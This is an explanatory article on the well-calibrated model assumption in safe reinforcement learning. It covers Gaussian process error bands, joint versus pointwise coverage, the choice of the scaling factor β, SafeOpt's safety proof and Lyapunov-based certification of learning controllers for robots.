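# The well-calibrated model assumption in safe reinforcement learning

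## Learning a model of an unknown system, and its uncertainty

Safe reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, studies controllers that improve by trial and error without causing harm while they learn. Many of its methods fit a probabilistic model to an unknown system, such as a robot, and allow only actions that are safe according to the model's error bounds. Their guarantees depend on the well-calibrated model assumption, which is roughly that, with high probability, the true system lies inside those bounds everywhere and at all times.

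### Trial and error on a physical system

Reinforcement learning deals with a system that changes over time in response to actions. The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, it would hold the position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. The *action* u is whatever the controller can set, such as the thrust of each motor. The *dynamics* f give the next state:

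x' = f(x, u) + ω

Here ω is random noise, such as a gust of wind. (Machine learning papers often write s and a for state and action; x and u come from control theory.) States and actions are real numbers, so an algorithm can never try them all. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action for each state, u = π(x), and a reward function scores every step. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. If f were known, this would be a standard optimal control problem, but in reinforcement learning f is unknown at the start (Berkenkamp, 2019, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*).

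Most learning algorithms get around this by acting partly at random, so that they eventually try everything and can tell which choices were good. In a simulator a bad action only wastes computing time, but a real quadrotor that tries every motor command will at some point try one that flips it over. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that ordinary algorithms deliver optimal policies only in the long run, and that the policies along the way may break the system or harm its surroundings. Its example is a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored at random. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) lists medical devices among the areas where learning controllers are kept out because they lack rigorous guarantees.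 In a medical device, a random action could be a random dose, and a patient can't be reset afterwards as a simulator can.

A learning algorithm can cause a crash even when it has a safety constraint. In one of Berkenkamp's experiments, an algorithm tuned two parameters of a real quadrotor's controller for a one-metre change of position. Its only safety constraint was on how well the vehicle tracked its target. The algorithm moved towards aggressive settings, which amplified the measurement noise, and the experiment ended with a serious crash. When a second constraint limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, the algorithm stopped exploring before it violated either constraint.

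Berkenkamp separates two sources of unsafe behaviour. Engineers may be able to say what safety means but not know the system, or they may have written down the wrong objective. The quadrotor crashed because tracking error was a poor stand-in for safety, which is much closer to the second. Even a perfect model of the tracking error would not have prevented the crash. The calibration assumption helps only with the first source, where the system is unknown but the description of what counts as unsafe is correct.

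For that first problem, the cautious approach is to start with something known to be safe, such as hovering, and move on to faster flight as data accumulate. How much safety this provides depends on what the engineer is willing to assume. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the algorithm only encourages through a penalty. Methods that use calibrated models mostly aim for the second kind. Brunke and colleagues also note that any such guarantee can only come from the assumptions in the problem's formal statement. For these methods, the strongest assumption is usually the one about the model.

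### Learning the dynamics, and two kinds of uncertainty

*Model-based* algorithms build a predictive model of the dynamics and derive the policy from it, whereas some other algorithms adjust the policy directly from observed rewards. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) describes a loop in which the algorithm runs the current policy on the real system, adds the observed transitions to the data, refits the model, and then optimises the policy in simulation. Each time step gives one data point, with the pair (x, u) as input and the next state as a noisy measurement of f(x, u).

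A model helps with safety because the algorithm can use it to examine an action before anyone tries that action on the machine. The algorithm need not learn all of the dynamics from scratch. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as a known part, taken from physics, plus an unknown error that the algorithm learns. The known part usually has some error. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robotic arm, whose textbook equations do not account for contact with the environment, inexact moments of inertia or mechanical wear.

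A learned model is wrong in places, of course, and an optimiser that trusts it everywhere will happily plan through those places. Planning with a model that carries uncertainty estimates reduces the effects of such errors, as *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) notes. Two kinds of uncertainty come into it:

- *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the system itself, the ω in the equation above. Two runs from the same starting state with the same actions end up in different places, and more data will not change that.
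- *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of f, and it shrinks as data come in.

Failing to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can prevent an algorithm from solving a task. Curi and colleagues tested several algorithms on swinging a pendulum upright, with a penalty on large actions. Algorithms that averaged over both kinds of uncertainty left the pendulum hanging, because the expected reward for swinging it up did not outweigh the penalty. Their own algorithm kept epistemic uncertainty separate, planned for the best case within it, and solved the task. A safe algorithm also separates the two, but plans for the worst case within the epistemic uncertainty.

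### Two assumptions about the function and the noise

Data from one state are worthless at another unless something ties the two together. If f could jump arbitrarily, a tiny change of policy could produce completely different behaviour, and an algorithm could never declare an unvisited state safe. The usual remedy is *Lipschitz continuity*. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

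|f(z) − f(z')| ≤ L · |z − z'|

Suppose the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and an exact measurement at some input is 0.5 below the safety limit. Then every input within a distance of 0.25 is also safe, even if it is untested. Berkenkamp and colleagues require both the dynamics and the policy to be Lipschitz continuous, so that the system they form together is also Lipschitz continuous.

Most of the theory also assumes that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large shocks are at least as rare as they would be under some Gaussian distribution. In the definition that Berkenkamp uses, the probability of a shock larger than s is at most exp(1 − s²/σ²), where σ sets the scale but is not quite the standard deviation. With σ = 1, a shock beyond 3 has probability at most about 0.0003, and one beyond 4 at most about 0.0000003. The assumption covers Gaussian noise and any zero-mean noise with a hard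 limit on its size, but excludes heavy-tailed noise, where occasional enormous shocks are part of normal operation.

### Gaussian process regression

The *Gaussian process* (GP) is the model with the best-developed theory. It treats the value of the unknown function at each input as a random variable. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a GP in the chapter *Regression* by requiring that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

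We write z for an input, which for a dynamics model is the state and action together. When the state has several coordinates, f below refers to one of them. The *kernel* k(z, z') is the covariance between the function's values at inputs z and z'. A common choice is the squared exponential, exp(−|z − z'|²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

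Given n noisy observations, collected in a vector y, the updated distribution is again a GP. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance at a new input z are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the data points, k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each data point, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount explained by the data. It describes only epistemic uncertainty about f, so λ must be added to get the variance of the next noisy measurement.

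With a single observation the matrices become ordinary numbers. Take a prior variance of 1, an observation y = 1, a kernel value of 0.8 between the new input and the data point, and λ = 0.01. Then

μ = 0.8 × 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.79

σ² = 1 − 0.8² / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.37, so σ ≈ 0.61

Under the squared exponential kernel, a value of 0.8 means the two inputs are about two thirds of a length-scale apart. Even that close, the first observation lowers the standard deviation at the new input only from 1 to 0.61. A second observation at the old data point lowers it to 0.60, and no number of repeats can bring it below that. One observation at the new input would cut it to about 0.10. Epistemic uncertainty therefore shrinks with data, but the data must come from close enough to the input in question, where a safe learner may not yet be allowed to go.

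The variance formula does not contain y, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, a surprising measurement does not widen the error bars. If the observation had been 3 instead of 1, the mean would have tripled to 2.38 and the standard deviation would still be 0.61.

The kernel also determines how much of the variation in the data is treated as noise. *Regression* demonstrates this with data drawn from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Refitting with the length-scale fixed at 0.3 gave a noise estimate of 0.00005, because a wigglier function could pass through nearly every point. With the length-scale fixed at 3, the estimate was 0.89, because most of the real variation was treated as noise. The true settings scored clearly better on the standard measure of fit, but the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, though clear in the definitions, still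 depends in practice on the kernel.

GPs can predict very accurately. Rasmussen and Williams tested one on a robot arm with seven joints, predicting a motor torque from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. They scaled squared error so that always guessing the average would score about 1. The GP scored 0.011, compared with 0.075 for linear regression and 0.104 for a rigid-body physics model. The comparison is a little unfair to the physics model because its parameters were fitted to a larger dataset. These scores are averages over 4,449 test cases, but a safety argument needs a bound on the error at each input, and that bound has to come from σ(z).

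### What the error bars mean

In the example, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations runs from −0.42 to 2.00. Calling this range a 95% interval is natural, but the term could mean two things.

A 95% Bayesian *credible interval* treats the data as fixed and the function as random. Of all the functions drawn from the prior that produce the observed data, about 95% pass through the interval. The GP formulas give this interval directly, provided the prior is right.

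A frequentist *confidence interval* treats the function as fixed and the noise as random. If someone repeated the experiment many times on the same system, with fresh noise each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. That percentage is the interval's *coverage*.

The Bayesian probability attached to a credible interval can differ greatly from the interval's coverage for a particular function. Suppose the true function equals 1 at the data point and 2.5 at the new input. If the experiment is repeated, the upper end of the 95% credible interval stays close to 2.00, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Reaching 2.5 would take a noise value of more than six standard deviations, so the interval's coverage for this function is practically zero. For a function that equals 1.5 at the new input, its coverage is practically 100%. The Bayesian figure is an average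 over functions weighted by the prior, under which only about two in a thousand of the functions that equal 1 at the data point reach 2.5 or more at the new input.

A robot has one set of dynamics, so bounds that fail for it do little for its safety, even if they would hold for most other robots. Fiedler and colleagues argue for the frequentist reading because robust control works with a set of possible systems and requires the real one to be in it. In their setting, the function is fixed and all the probability comes from the noise. Frequentist results still use the GP formulas for μ(z) and σ(z), but replace the "two" in "two standard deviations" with a *scaling factor* β, whose size depends partly on an assumed limit on how complex the function is. In the example, β = 3 would raise the coverage for the awkward function from practically zero to about 91%.

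A *pointwise* interval has its stated coverage at each input separately, while a *confidence band* has to contain the whole function at once. If errors were independent, the chance that 95% intervals at 100 inputs all contain the function would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring inputs of a GP are strongly correlated, so the actual chance is higher, but generally still below 95%. The shaded regions in most plots of GPs, including those in *Regression*, are pointwise.

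Intervals that each hold at a single input must be widened to form a band that holds at all inputs at once. The crudest way is to split the permitted failure probability among the inputs. For 100 inputs and a total of 5%, each interval may fail with probability 0.05%, so it must extend about 3.5 standard deviations either side of the mean instead of 2. Berkenkamp describes how continuity arguments extend the guarantee from a finite grid to the inputs in between, and how a similar split covers every round of learning, since the model changes whenever new data arrive.

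The extra width matters even if narrower intervals would fail at only one input in twenty, because a learning controller does not choose inputs at random. It searches for inputs where the model predicts high reward and no danger, so it tends to find those where the model overestimates reward or underestimates danger.

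## What the calibration assumption says

A safe learner needs a band that contains the true dynamics at every input it might choose, and many papers simply assume that their model supplies one. In symbols, the calibration assumption is

P( |f(x, u) − μ_t(x, u)| ≤ β_t · σ_t(x, u) for all x, all u and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here μ_t and σ_t are the model's mean and standard deviation after t rounds of data, β_t is the scaling factor for that round, and δ is the failure probability, say 5%. A model is *well-calibrated* if it satisfies this statement. The inequality applies to a single step of the dynamics, from one state to the next.

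Berkenkamp and colleagues built their safety guarantee on this assumption, and they point out that for safety alone any well-calibrated model will do, whether or not it is a Gaussian process. Curi and colleagues use the assumption for an algorithm with no safety constraints. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, call it very common in the literature. The formula contains several separate requirements, and a model can meet some of them while failing others.

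### Every input and every output

"All x and all u" literally includes states that the robot will never reach and actions that no sensible policy would take, because nobody can tell in advance which states and actions the optimiser will evaluate. Ganguly and colleagues add a third input, the action of another agent, such as a driver who may or may not make room for a merging car. Their band must also hold for every action that agent could take.

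A dynamics model predicts several numbers at once, and there are two ways to handle them. Curi and colleagues require the inequality for each coordinate of the state separately. Berkenkamp and colleagues add up the errors over all coordinates and compare the total with β times the total of the standard deviations. (Strictly, they take the trace of the square root of the covariance matrix, which equals that total when the model treats the coordinates as independent.)

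Suppose σ is 0.1 for a position and 0.5 for a velocity, and β = 2. The coordinate-wise version allows an error of at most 0.2 in the position and 1 in the velocity. The summed version only limits the total error to 1.2, so the position could be off by 1.1 if the velocity is off by at most 0.1. This difference matters if the position is the distance to a wall. A model that satisfies the coordinate-wise version also satisfies the summed one with the same β, but the converse doesn't hold.

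### One probability for all of it

The probability 1 − δ applies to every "for all" jointly. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by putting them all inside a single probability. If "for all x" moves outside the brackets, the statement becomes the much weaker pointwise one.

Recall that 100 inputs with independent errors need a β of about 3.5, not 2, for joint 95% coverage. For other numbers of inputs, again with independent Gaussian errors, the same calculation gives:

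| Independent inputs | Chance that every interval holds with β = 2 | β needed for joint 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 5.4 |

The required β grows slowly with the number of inputs. Going from a hundred to a million adds only about two standard deviations. But the calculation assumes that the Gaussian curve is accurate five standard deviations out, where hardly anyone has data. A real state space also has infinitely many inputs, and β stays finite there only because values at neighbouring inputs are correlated. The pointwise reading is tempting in practice. In their pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 and acknowledged that their condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

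Safety proofs need the joint version because they use the band at many points. The main proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts by defining a single event, in which the error bounds hold for all times and all states together. That event has probability at least 1 − δ, and the rest of the proof assumes it and uses no further probabilities. With pointwise 95% intervals, a proof that added up the risks would have to add 5% to its bound on the probability of failure for every state it relied on. After twenty states the bound would reach 100%, and the proof would guarantee nothing.

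The same applies over time, since each round produces a new band. Suppose someone repeatedly measures a fixed quantity with Gaussian noise and, after each measurement, reports the average so far plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the chance that at least one has missed it is about 19% after ten measurements and about 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the measurements continue. A learner that acts on the latest interval every round needs all of them to contain the true value.

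The remedy is to split the failure probability δ over the rounds, as Berkenkamp describes. For example, round t can get a share of 6δ/(π²t²), because these shares add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. With δ = 5%, the first round may fail with probability 3% and the hundredth with probability 0.0003%. For 100 independent inputs, β is then about 5.5 in the hundredth round, compared with 3.5 if only a single round had to be covered. This is why β has a subscript t, and why Ganguly and colleagues, among others, let it grow.

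In *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023) estimate, before anyone runs a policy, how badly it might perform, using only a dataset that other agents collected. They fit one model to one dataset and need only one band, so their version of the assumption drops the time index but still covers all inputs and all output coordinates.

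### Fixed function, random noise, chosen data

On the frequentist reading, the probability 1 − δ is over the noise only. Berkenkamp remarks that an adversary could even choose f, as long as f respects the assumed limit on complexity.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) instead takes a Bayesian approach, treating f as a random draw from a GP. This is practical because the kernel's settings, such as its length-scale, are usually unknown too, and a prior over them gives a straightforward way to narrow down the candidates. According to the paper, this method has no evident frequentist counterpart. Scampicchio and colleagues nevertheless recommend non-Bayesian bounds where a controller needs robust safety guarantees.

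The band must also hold when the learner chooses its own data. Many statistical bounds assume that the inputs were fixed beforehand. A safe learner violates this assumption because it picks each input after looking at the earlier measurements, so its choices depend on the noise in those measurements. It goes to regions that noise has made look safe and avoids regions that noise has made look dangerous, so it never collects the data that would correct the impression of danger.

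Fiedler and colleagues state two conditions under which a bound can still hold. The next input may depend on everything observed so far but not on the noise in the next measurement, and that noise must be sub-Gaussian whatever has happened before. An algorithm that chooses each input before measuring automatically meets the condition on inputs. The condition on the noise is harder to meet. For example, if a gust of wind lasts for several time steps, part of the next noise term is predictable from the last one, and the theorem no longer applies as stated.

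### Forecast calibration

"Calibrated" more commonly refers to *forecast calibration*, which means that 90% intervals contain about 90% of the observed outcomes, 50% intervals contain about half of them, and so on. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To check a dynamics model, an engineer holds back some transitions from training and counts how many fall inside the model's intervals.

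The share of outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals is an average over inputs. Suppose a drone model's 90% intervals contain 900 of 1,000 held-out outcomes. The model passes the calibration test, but all 100 misses may come from flight close to the ground, where the drone has to go to land and where every interval was wrong.

The outcomes also include noise, which can hide an error in the model's estimate of the function. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports an epistemic σ of 0.01 while its mean is off by 0.1 everywhere. The true function then lies ten epistemic standard deviations from the mean, so a band with β = 5 misses it at every input. Yet the model's 90% intervals for the next state, which extend about 1.64 to either side of its mean, contain 89.8% of the outcomes. Even with 100,000 held-out transitions, an engineer could not be confident that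 the shortfall was not due to chance.

In other cases forecast calibration is the stricter property, because it also rules out intervals that are too wide. If a model's 90% intervals contain 99% of the outcomes, the model is miscalibrated and its intervals should be narrower. Practical comparisons of intervals also favour narrow ones. For example, *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) ranks methods by a score that combines the coverage of test points with the width of the intervals. By contrast, only true values outside the band violate the calibration assumption, so a very wide band easily satisfies it.

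Neither property implies the other, but papers on neural networks sometimes conflate them. Curi and colleagues write that neural networks are not calibrated in general but that recalibration can make them satisfy the assumption. Rothfuss and colleagues recalibrate their networks on held-out data and state that this does not guarantee calibration in the formal sense, although the resulting estimates were reliably conservative in their experiments. The examples above support the view of Rothfuss and colleagues.

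### Some β exists, but which?

Berkenkamp and colleagues, Curi and colleagues, and Sukhija and colleagues all require that "there exists" a suitable β, which is a very weak condition if read literally.

Suppose the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, f and μ_t are continuous, and σ_t is continuous and never zero. Then the ratio |f − μ_t| / σ_t has a maximum over the region, and any β above that maximum gives a band that contains f. The maximum varies with the noise in the data but is always finite, so for each round t we can choose a β_t that the maximum exceeds with probability at most 6δ/(π²t²). These choices of β_t satisfy the assumption for all inputs and all rounds.

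This argument does not require the model to be accurate. A model that ignores the data and always predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1 satisfies the assumption, provided β is larger than the largest value of |f|. The only restrictive condition is that σ_t is never zero. A GP with a squared exponential kernel and noisy data meets this condition, but an ensemble of neural networks that uses the spread of its members' predictions as σ may not. Where all the members make the same wrong prediction, σ is zero and no β can make the band contain the true value.

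An algorithm, however, needs an actual value of β to run. Sukhija and colleagues list the initial β as an input to their pseudo-code, right after a definition that states only that such a β exists. The value also determines how cautious the algorithm is. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that switches to a conservative backup policy when the predicted future cost gets too high. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty, weighted in proportion to β. If an engineer enters half the correct β, the penalty is half what the proof requires, and the learner may switch to the backup policy too late.

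The data alone do not determine β. In the earlier example with a single observation, the model predicted 0.79 at a new input, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the true value there is 2.5, β must be at least 2.8, and if it is 10, β must be at least 15. The observation is the same in both cases, so choosing between these values of β requires knowing how far the function can rise between the old input and the new one.

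Berkenkamp acknowledges that the definition places an assumption on the model, whereas in practice one would rather make an assumption about f and derive calibration from it. For GPs, the usual assumption is a bound on the RKHS norm of f, which measures the function's complexity. This bound gives explicit formulas for β. For other models, Berkenkamp adds, practitioners may trust the intervals enough to assume calibration directly. That is a legitimate choice, but the guarantee then depends on whether their trust is justified.

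A known β must also be small enough to use. Fiedler and colleagues ask for a bound that an engineer can evaluate numerically and that is not too conservative, because a controller has to work for every system inside the band, and if the band is very wide, such a controller may not exist. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines algorithms that tune a controller's parameters on the real machine while avoiding unsafe settings. It reports that every earlier implementation appears to have replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually the constant 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that this invalidates the safety guarantees. A suitable β still exists, but nobody has shown that the heuristic value is suitable.

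### Sets of functions and sets of next states

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, write the assumption in terms of sets. Let Q_t be the set of all functions that stay inside the band of round t, at every input and in every coordinate. The model is well-calibrated if

P( f ∈ Q_0 ∩ Q_1 ∩ Q_2 ∩ … ) ≥ 1 − δ

As and colleagues credit the definition to Rothfuss and colleagues and extend it to all rounds. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) cites the same source. The set and band versions are mathematically equivalent, since f belongs to all the sets exactly when it lies inside all the bands. But the set notation suggests a useful step, keeping a running intersection so that each round can only remove candidates.

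Suppose the interval at some input runs from 0.2 to 1.4 after the first round and from 0.5 to 1.8 after the second, perhaps because the mean moved or β grew. If the safety limit is 1.5, the input would be certified after the first round but lose its certificate after the second. The intersection of the two intervals runs from 0.5 to 1.4, so using it keeps the input certified. Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect their intervals for this reason.

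If the band misses f even once, at one input, the intersection excludes f permanently, however accurate the later models become. If a third interval ran from 1.5 to 1.9, the intersection would be empty, which would prove that at least one of the bands was wrong. Checking for an empty intersection is one of the few ways to detect a failure of the assumption from data without knowing f. Some failures will go undetected, because wrong intervals can overlap indefinitely.

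Wendl and colleagues allow the first set in the sequence to come from a simulator, without a GP or any data on the real system, provided someone can bound the gap between the simulator and reality. The set then contains every function within that bound of the simulator. An engineer has to vouch for the bound, much as with a norm bound in the GP case, but a statement like "the simulator is never off by more than 5 centimetres per step" is at least easier to discuss with the people who built the robot.

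Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, drop the probability altogether. Their model F assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states, and it is well-calibrated if that set always contains the true one:

f(x, u) ∈ F(x, u) for all x and all u

The definition from Yang and colleagues has no σ, β or δ. They consider noise-free systems whose constraints must always hold, so an unlikely next state counts as much as a likely one. If an estimate of f is never off by more than r, a ball of radius r around the estimate is a suitable set. A learned band also gives a set for each state and action, consisting of the next states it allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, these sets meet the definition, and any argument based on it then also applies to the learned model of a noise-free system.

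A set that contains every conceivable state also meets the definition, but it leaves the learner with no action it can certify as safe. Yang and colleagues confine exploration to a *feasible zone*, a collection of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraints and every possible next state is also in the zone. If any state could come next and even one is forbidden, the zone is empty. Smaller sets allow a larger zone. Suppose a cart is one metre from a wall and its model predicts its next position to within 10 centimetres. The cart may take any action whose predicted end point is at least 10 centimetres short of the wall, as long as it can still stop from there. If the model is only accurate to within 1.2 metres, the cart has no certified action, not even standing still.

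## How a covering band becomes a safety certificate

If every next state that a model allows is safe, and the true next state is one of them, then the true next state is safe. Yang and colleagues apply this inference to their sets of possible next states, which involve no probability. The same inference works for a learned band whenever the band contains the true function.

### The good event

Let the *good event* be that the band contains the true function at all inputs and in all rounds. A safety proof shows, by plain inequalities, that the learner never does anything unsafe when this event occurs. The calibration assumption then supplies the probability:

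P(the learner is safe at all times) ≥ P(good event) ≥ 1 − δ

Researchers treat the assumption as foundational because the second inequality is the only statistical step in the proof. Suppose an engineer believes δ is 5%, but the band contains the function everywhere with a probability of only 30%. Every later step of the proof is still correct, but the proof guarantees safety with a probability of only 30%.

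A covering band is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the band misses the function somewhere, the proof no longer applies, but the learner may never visit that place, or the error may be harmless. The probability of an accident can therefore be much lower than δ, and a run without accidents is only weak evidence that the band covered the function.

One good event can support several conclusions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) shows, for example, that keeping a running intersection of the intervals adds no failure probability. Ganguly and colleagues need the same event for exploration. They point out that when a model is not well-calibrated, following its uncertainty does not provably lead a learner to useful data.

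### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the simplest algorithm with a proof of this kind. The learner picks an input x from a finite set, such as a list of controller settings, and observes a noisy value of f(x). It looks for the input with the highest value, but it must never try one whose value is below a threshold h. The problem has no dynamics, so a choice has no effect on later trials.

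SafeOpt starts with a GP model, a Lipschitz constant L and an initial safe set S₀, which contains at least one input that is known to be safe. In each round t it does the following:

1. It computes the lower end ℓ_t(x) and the upper end of the band at each input, intersected with all earlier bands.
2. It forms the new safe set S_t from every input x' for which some x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L · |x − x'| ≥ h.
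3. Within S_t, it looks for inputs that could still turn out to be the best, and for inputs that could enlarge the safe set if their values were as high as the band allows.
4. Of all these, it tries the one with the widest interval and updates the model.

Suppose h = 1, L = 2 and only the input 0 is known to be safe. After a few measurements, the band at 0 runs from 1.4 to 1.8. Its lower end is 0.4 above the threshold, so the safe set extends to 0.2. The algorithm then measures at 0.2 until the band there runs from 1.5 to 1.9, which extends the safe set to 0.45.

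The safety proof is short. Sui and colleagues left the details to a longer version of their paper, but *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* prints them. For any input x' in S_t, the rule in step 2 supplies an x in the previous safe set such that

h ≤ ℓ_t(x) − L · |x − x'| ≤ f(x) − L · |x − x'| ≤ f(x')

The first inequality is the rule. The second holds on the good event, because f(x) is then at least ℓ_t(x), and the third follows from Lipschitz continuity. The initial set is safe by assumption, so by induction every later safe set contains only safe inputs, and SafeOpt tries only inputs from these sets.

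The step from one round to the next uses only the band at x, not the fact that x is safe, although the paper presents the argument as an induction. A wrong band at a safe input can therefore certify an unsafe one. In the example, suppose noise has pushed the band at 0.2 too high and the true value there is 1.1. The input 0.2 is still safe, but with L = 2 the function may fall to 0.6 at 0.45, an input the algorithm has also certified.

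The safety proof uses only the lower end of the band. If the upper end is wrong, SafeOpt may miss the best input, but it will not try an unsafe one. Sui and colleagues write that the algorithm's correctness "crucially relies" on sorting inputs correctly, which requires conservative bounds. They also warn that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm down considerably.

They also describe a variant that certifies x' directly when ℓ_t(x') ≥ h. The proof is then h ≤ ℓ_t(x') ≤ f(x'), which needs no Lipschitz constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt work without one. The variant relies more heavily on calibration because it uses the band at inputs that nobody has been allowed to try, whereas the original rule uses it only at inputs already in the safe set, where the learner can take measurements.

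The initial safe set is SafeOpt's starting point and also limits where it can go. SafeOpt expands outwards in small certified steps, so it cannot cross a gap of unsafe inputs to reach a better region on the other side. Sui and colleagues therefore prove near-optimality only among the inputs it can reach safely. With probability at least 1 − δ, every input tried is safe, and after a finite number of rounds SafeOpt has found an input within ε of the best one it could have reached safely while learning f only to accuracy ε.

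Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the input with the highest upper bound and has no safe set. On 100 random functions, GP-UCB tried a number of unsafe inputs and SafeOpt hardly any. But the functions came from the same GP prior that the model used, so the band was tested under favorable conditions. They also tested both algorithms on real film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across users, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations "only very rarely". That is a good result for films, but a hospital would need to know the actual rate. In data on electrical stimulation of injured rats' spinal cords, GP-UCB again violated the threshold quickly, while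 SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

Real machines usually have more than one constraint. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* handles this by treating the constraints as a single function with one extra input, the constraint's index. A guarantee that covers all inputs then also covers all constraints, with a single failure probability. The algorithm tries a new setting only if it passes the test for every constraint. Berkenkamp used this version to tune the quadrotor described earlier.

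### From settings to places

A robot can't jump directly to any state. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* adapts the argument to a rover that moves between the cells of a map, where the result of each action is known in advance but the safety of each cell is not. Even if a cell is certified as safe, the rover should enter it only if it can get there without crossing a hazard, such as a cliff, and can get out again. It might not be able to climb out of a crater, for example.

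The algorithm therefore adds two conditions to SafeOpt's rule. The rover must be able to enter the new cell from the previous safe set and return to that set through certified cells. The safety proof uses the same chain of inequalities as before, with cells in place of settings. The band comes from a weighted average of nearby measurements instead of a GP, but this does not affect the argument once the good event has occurred.

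In a test on elevation data from Mars, slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the map. The new algorithm never entered an unsafe cell, while a GP-based algorithm entered one during exploration. One violation is too little evidence to rank the two methods. The experimenters also picked the GP method's length-scales and fixed β themselves, and a proof applies to such a run only if those choices make the band valid.

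### Certifying an endless future with a one-step model

When the dynamics are unknown, a state can be harmless now and still make failure unavoidable. A pendulum that leans too far will fall if its motor is too weak to pull it back, even if it has not hit anything yet. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore define safety by the *region of attraction* of a policy. A system that starts inside this region stays there and eventually converges to a goal state, such as the upright position.

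A policy's safety can be checked with a *Lyapunov function* v, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. In mechanical systems, energy is often a good choice. If a single step of the policy lowers v from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal, the system can never leave this set, because leaving would require v to rise above c. By a standard theorem from control theory, the system also converges to the goal. A model that predicts one step ahead is therefore enough to certify the policy's behavior for all future steps.

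If there are walls or other forbidden states, the engineer picks c small enough that the set excludes them. Berkenkamp shows that the policy then also avoids those states.

With unknown dynamics, nobody can compute v at the true next state, but the band gives an upper bound. Let L_v be the Lipschitz constant of v. On the good event, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction μ, so v at the next state is at most

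U(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v · β · σ(x, u)

If U(x, u) < v(x), the step certainly lowers v. But the set contains infinitely many states, and a computer can only check a grid. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes v(x) by at most L_v · τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π · τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, so the input to the dynamics moves by at most (1 + L_π) · τ. With a Lipschitz constant L_f for the dynamics, v at the next state then changes by at most L_v · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ. The check at each grid point therefore includes a margin for both changes:

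U(x, u) < v(x) − [L_v · L_f · (1 + L_π) + L_v] · τ

By Theorem 2 in the paper, if every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes this check, then the whole set of states with v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

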